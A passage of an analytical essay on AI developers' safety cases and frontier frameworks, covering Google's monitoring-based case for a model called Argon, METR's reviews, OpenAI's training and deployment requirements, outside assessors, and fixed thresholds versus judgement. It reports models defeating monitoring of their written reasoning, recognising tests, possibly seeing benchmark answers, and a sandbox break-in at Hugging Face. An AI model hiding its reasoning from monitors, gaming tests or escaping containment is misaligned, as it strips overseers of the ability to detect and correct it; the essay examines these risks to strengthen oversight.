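The third level is a clear change from Google's scheming safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Google could no longer rely on that kind of argument for Argon and had to give more weight to monitoring. thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance gives some protection, because a model hiding its plans may be unable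 to carry out a difficult one, but less against harm that takes little reasoning.

Argon was also much better at recognising tests, and the evidence on how much this affected its results was mixed. The blogger found many of the scores hard to interpret and complained that Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, always choosing a comparison that Argon won. Google said that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" but didn't give the thresholds, so readers can't judge how demanding they were.

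### METR's judgements without a reliable figure

In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, even though it considered none of its time-horizon figures for the model robust. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

An imprecise measurement can be enough to answer a question if every plausible value leads to the same answer. Suppose that a model's time horizon is somewhere between 10 and 100 hours, and that running a research programme without people would require a horizon of many months. The model falls short even at the top of its range. The same measurement would be much less useful for deciding whether the model could do a week's work alone, since a working week of 40 hours lies inside the range.

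METR's judgement depends on how far the model is from fully automating AI research and on other evidence about what it can do. The judgement covers only that extreme capability. A model could greatly speed up AI research, or sabotage it, without being able to automate all of it, so a developer that cited METR's conclusion as evidence against those dangers would be claiming more than METR did.

METR has taken a similar approach in its reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Anthropic concluded in its 2025 pilot report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed but disputed some of the reasoning. It also accepted the main conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, although it doubted that the alignment assessment would have caught a misaligned model.

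A reviewer may agree with a safety claim mainly because current models aren't yet capable of much sabotage, but that reason will disappear as models improve. Reviewers who agree with a claim should therefore say which evidence they relied on, so that a developer can't reuse a favourable verdict for a later model when the main reason for it no longer holds.

The reviews leave the decision with Anthropic. METR can say that an argument is weak, but the burden of proof has little effect if the company can go ahead regardless.

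### OpenAI's requirements for safety cases

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply to an earlier decision, whether to continue a reinforcement learning run. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Developers should also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run), set up live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

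Two of the recommendations directly protect the quality of later evidence. The first is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded in training for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide what it is doing. The second is to track how often models recognise tests, and to block further training when the rate passes specific thresholds. The second is unusual because it limits how unreliable the tests may become, separately from any limit on their results. A company that followed it would have to stop training once its alignment results became uninformative, even if they were all favourable.

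By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. The company said it needed "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and that these requirements had slowed its releases. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

The evidence a model needs depends on its stage of development. During research, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies on sandboxes with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape them. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. This fits the loss-ratio rule, since misbehaviour in a secure sandbox does less harm than the same behaviour on a customer's computer. But the approach depends on the sandbox being secure. The break-in at Hugging Face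 happened during a test, when containment should have made a misaligned model less dangerous.

OpenAI requires an argument for safety but has not published a figure for how strong the evidence must be at each stage. It says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but does not specify when a review is compulsory.

The outside assessors might help with that. The evaluation company Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi lists the four claims that it will assess:

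- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The second and third claims rest on null results, and the strength of that evidence depends on the fourth. If the reasoning behind subversion would usually go undetected, the absence of recorded attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo should therefore assess the fourth claim first and most carefully. It is also the claim that OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra most clearly call into question.

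ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other assessments. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. This gives outsiders a better check than a company's own summary, although they still won't see all the evidence.

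### Judgement or fixed thresholds

Since 2025, companies have been willing to add safeguards on weak evidence of danger, and have then released their models on evidence that was often no stronger.

| Model | Danger the company acted on | What release relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Help with biological weapons, not ruled out | ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology, without definitive evidence | Safeguards for High |
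| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, shown by working attacks | Safeguards, and tests with no misbehaviour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | Protections, and the judgement that it was below CB-2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Three levels it might be approaching | Safeguards and monitoring |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in two other fields | Safeguards, and the judgement that it was below Critical in biology |

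Developers have good reason to leave room for judgement when results are inconclusive. A fixed pass mark on ExploitBench would have been useless for Astra, which scored 100 per cent but might have seen the answers. OpenAI learned more from the new tests it then built and from two zero-days that the model found without being asked. No rule written in 2023, when OpenAI published its first framework, could have specified that evidence. Judgement also allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to add safeguards before they could prove that a model was dangerous.

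OpenAI also doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers have not met before. That is a fair reason not to copy aviation's numbers, but a weaker reason for stating no numbers at all, since a company that knows less about its product should usually leave a wider margin.

Stelling and colleagues make the most systematic case against so much discretion. The twelve frameworks they assessed scored between 8 and 34 per cent on their criteria, with a median of 18. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Outsiders therefore can't easily predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion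 would score 54 per cent, so the novelty of the problem can't fully explain the low scores.

Those scores are limited because the researchers compared the frameworks with an ideal they had adapted from other industries, and scored what companies had written, not what they did. The frameworks have also changed since the study. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 shows that a company can be more careful than its framework requires. But that extra care is optional, so a reader of the framework can't tell whether the company will take it again.

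Critics also worry that developers will move thresholds that become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said the changes tightened its standards, and several clearly did. But a company that rewrites a threshold while a model is close to it can't easily show that the model's results didn't influence the change.

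Published records of changes would help outsiders judge this. For example, OpenAI (2026) notes in the change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card that it updated some alignment evaluations after release and added the model's results on the new versions. Stelling and colleagues want published change logs for frameworks too, with a reason for each change.

Companies relied more on judgement in 2026. thezvi observes that they increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. This works if a company has a strong safety culture and respects the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. thezvi thinks the three companies' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything. But in November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company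 puts growth ahead of safety. He called the break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Using judgement to tighten a requirement is easier to defend than using it to loosen one. A company that relaxes a threshold on a hunch transfers risk to everyone else, usually to its own benefit, whereas an extra safeguard may annoy its customers. Developers could therefore keep the freedom to tighten their requirements at any time but follow a fixed procedure to loosen them. OpenAI's clause about rivals already contains part of such a procedure. Before it adjusts its requirements, the company has to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. At present, OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether it had met those conditions, and the procedure would be a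 much better safeguard if someone outside the company decided instead.
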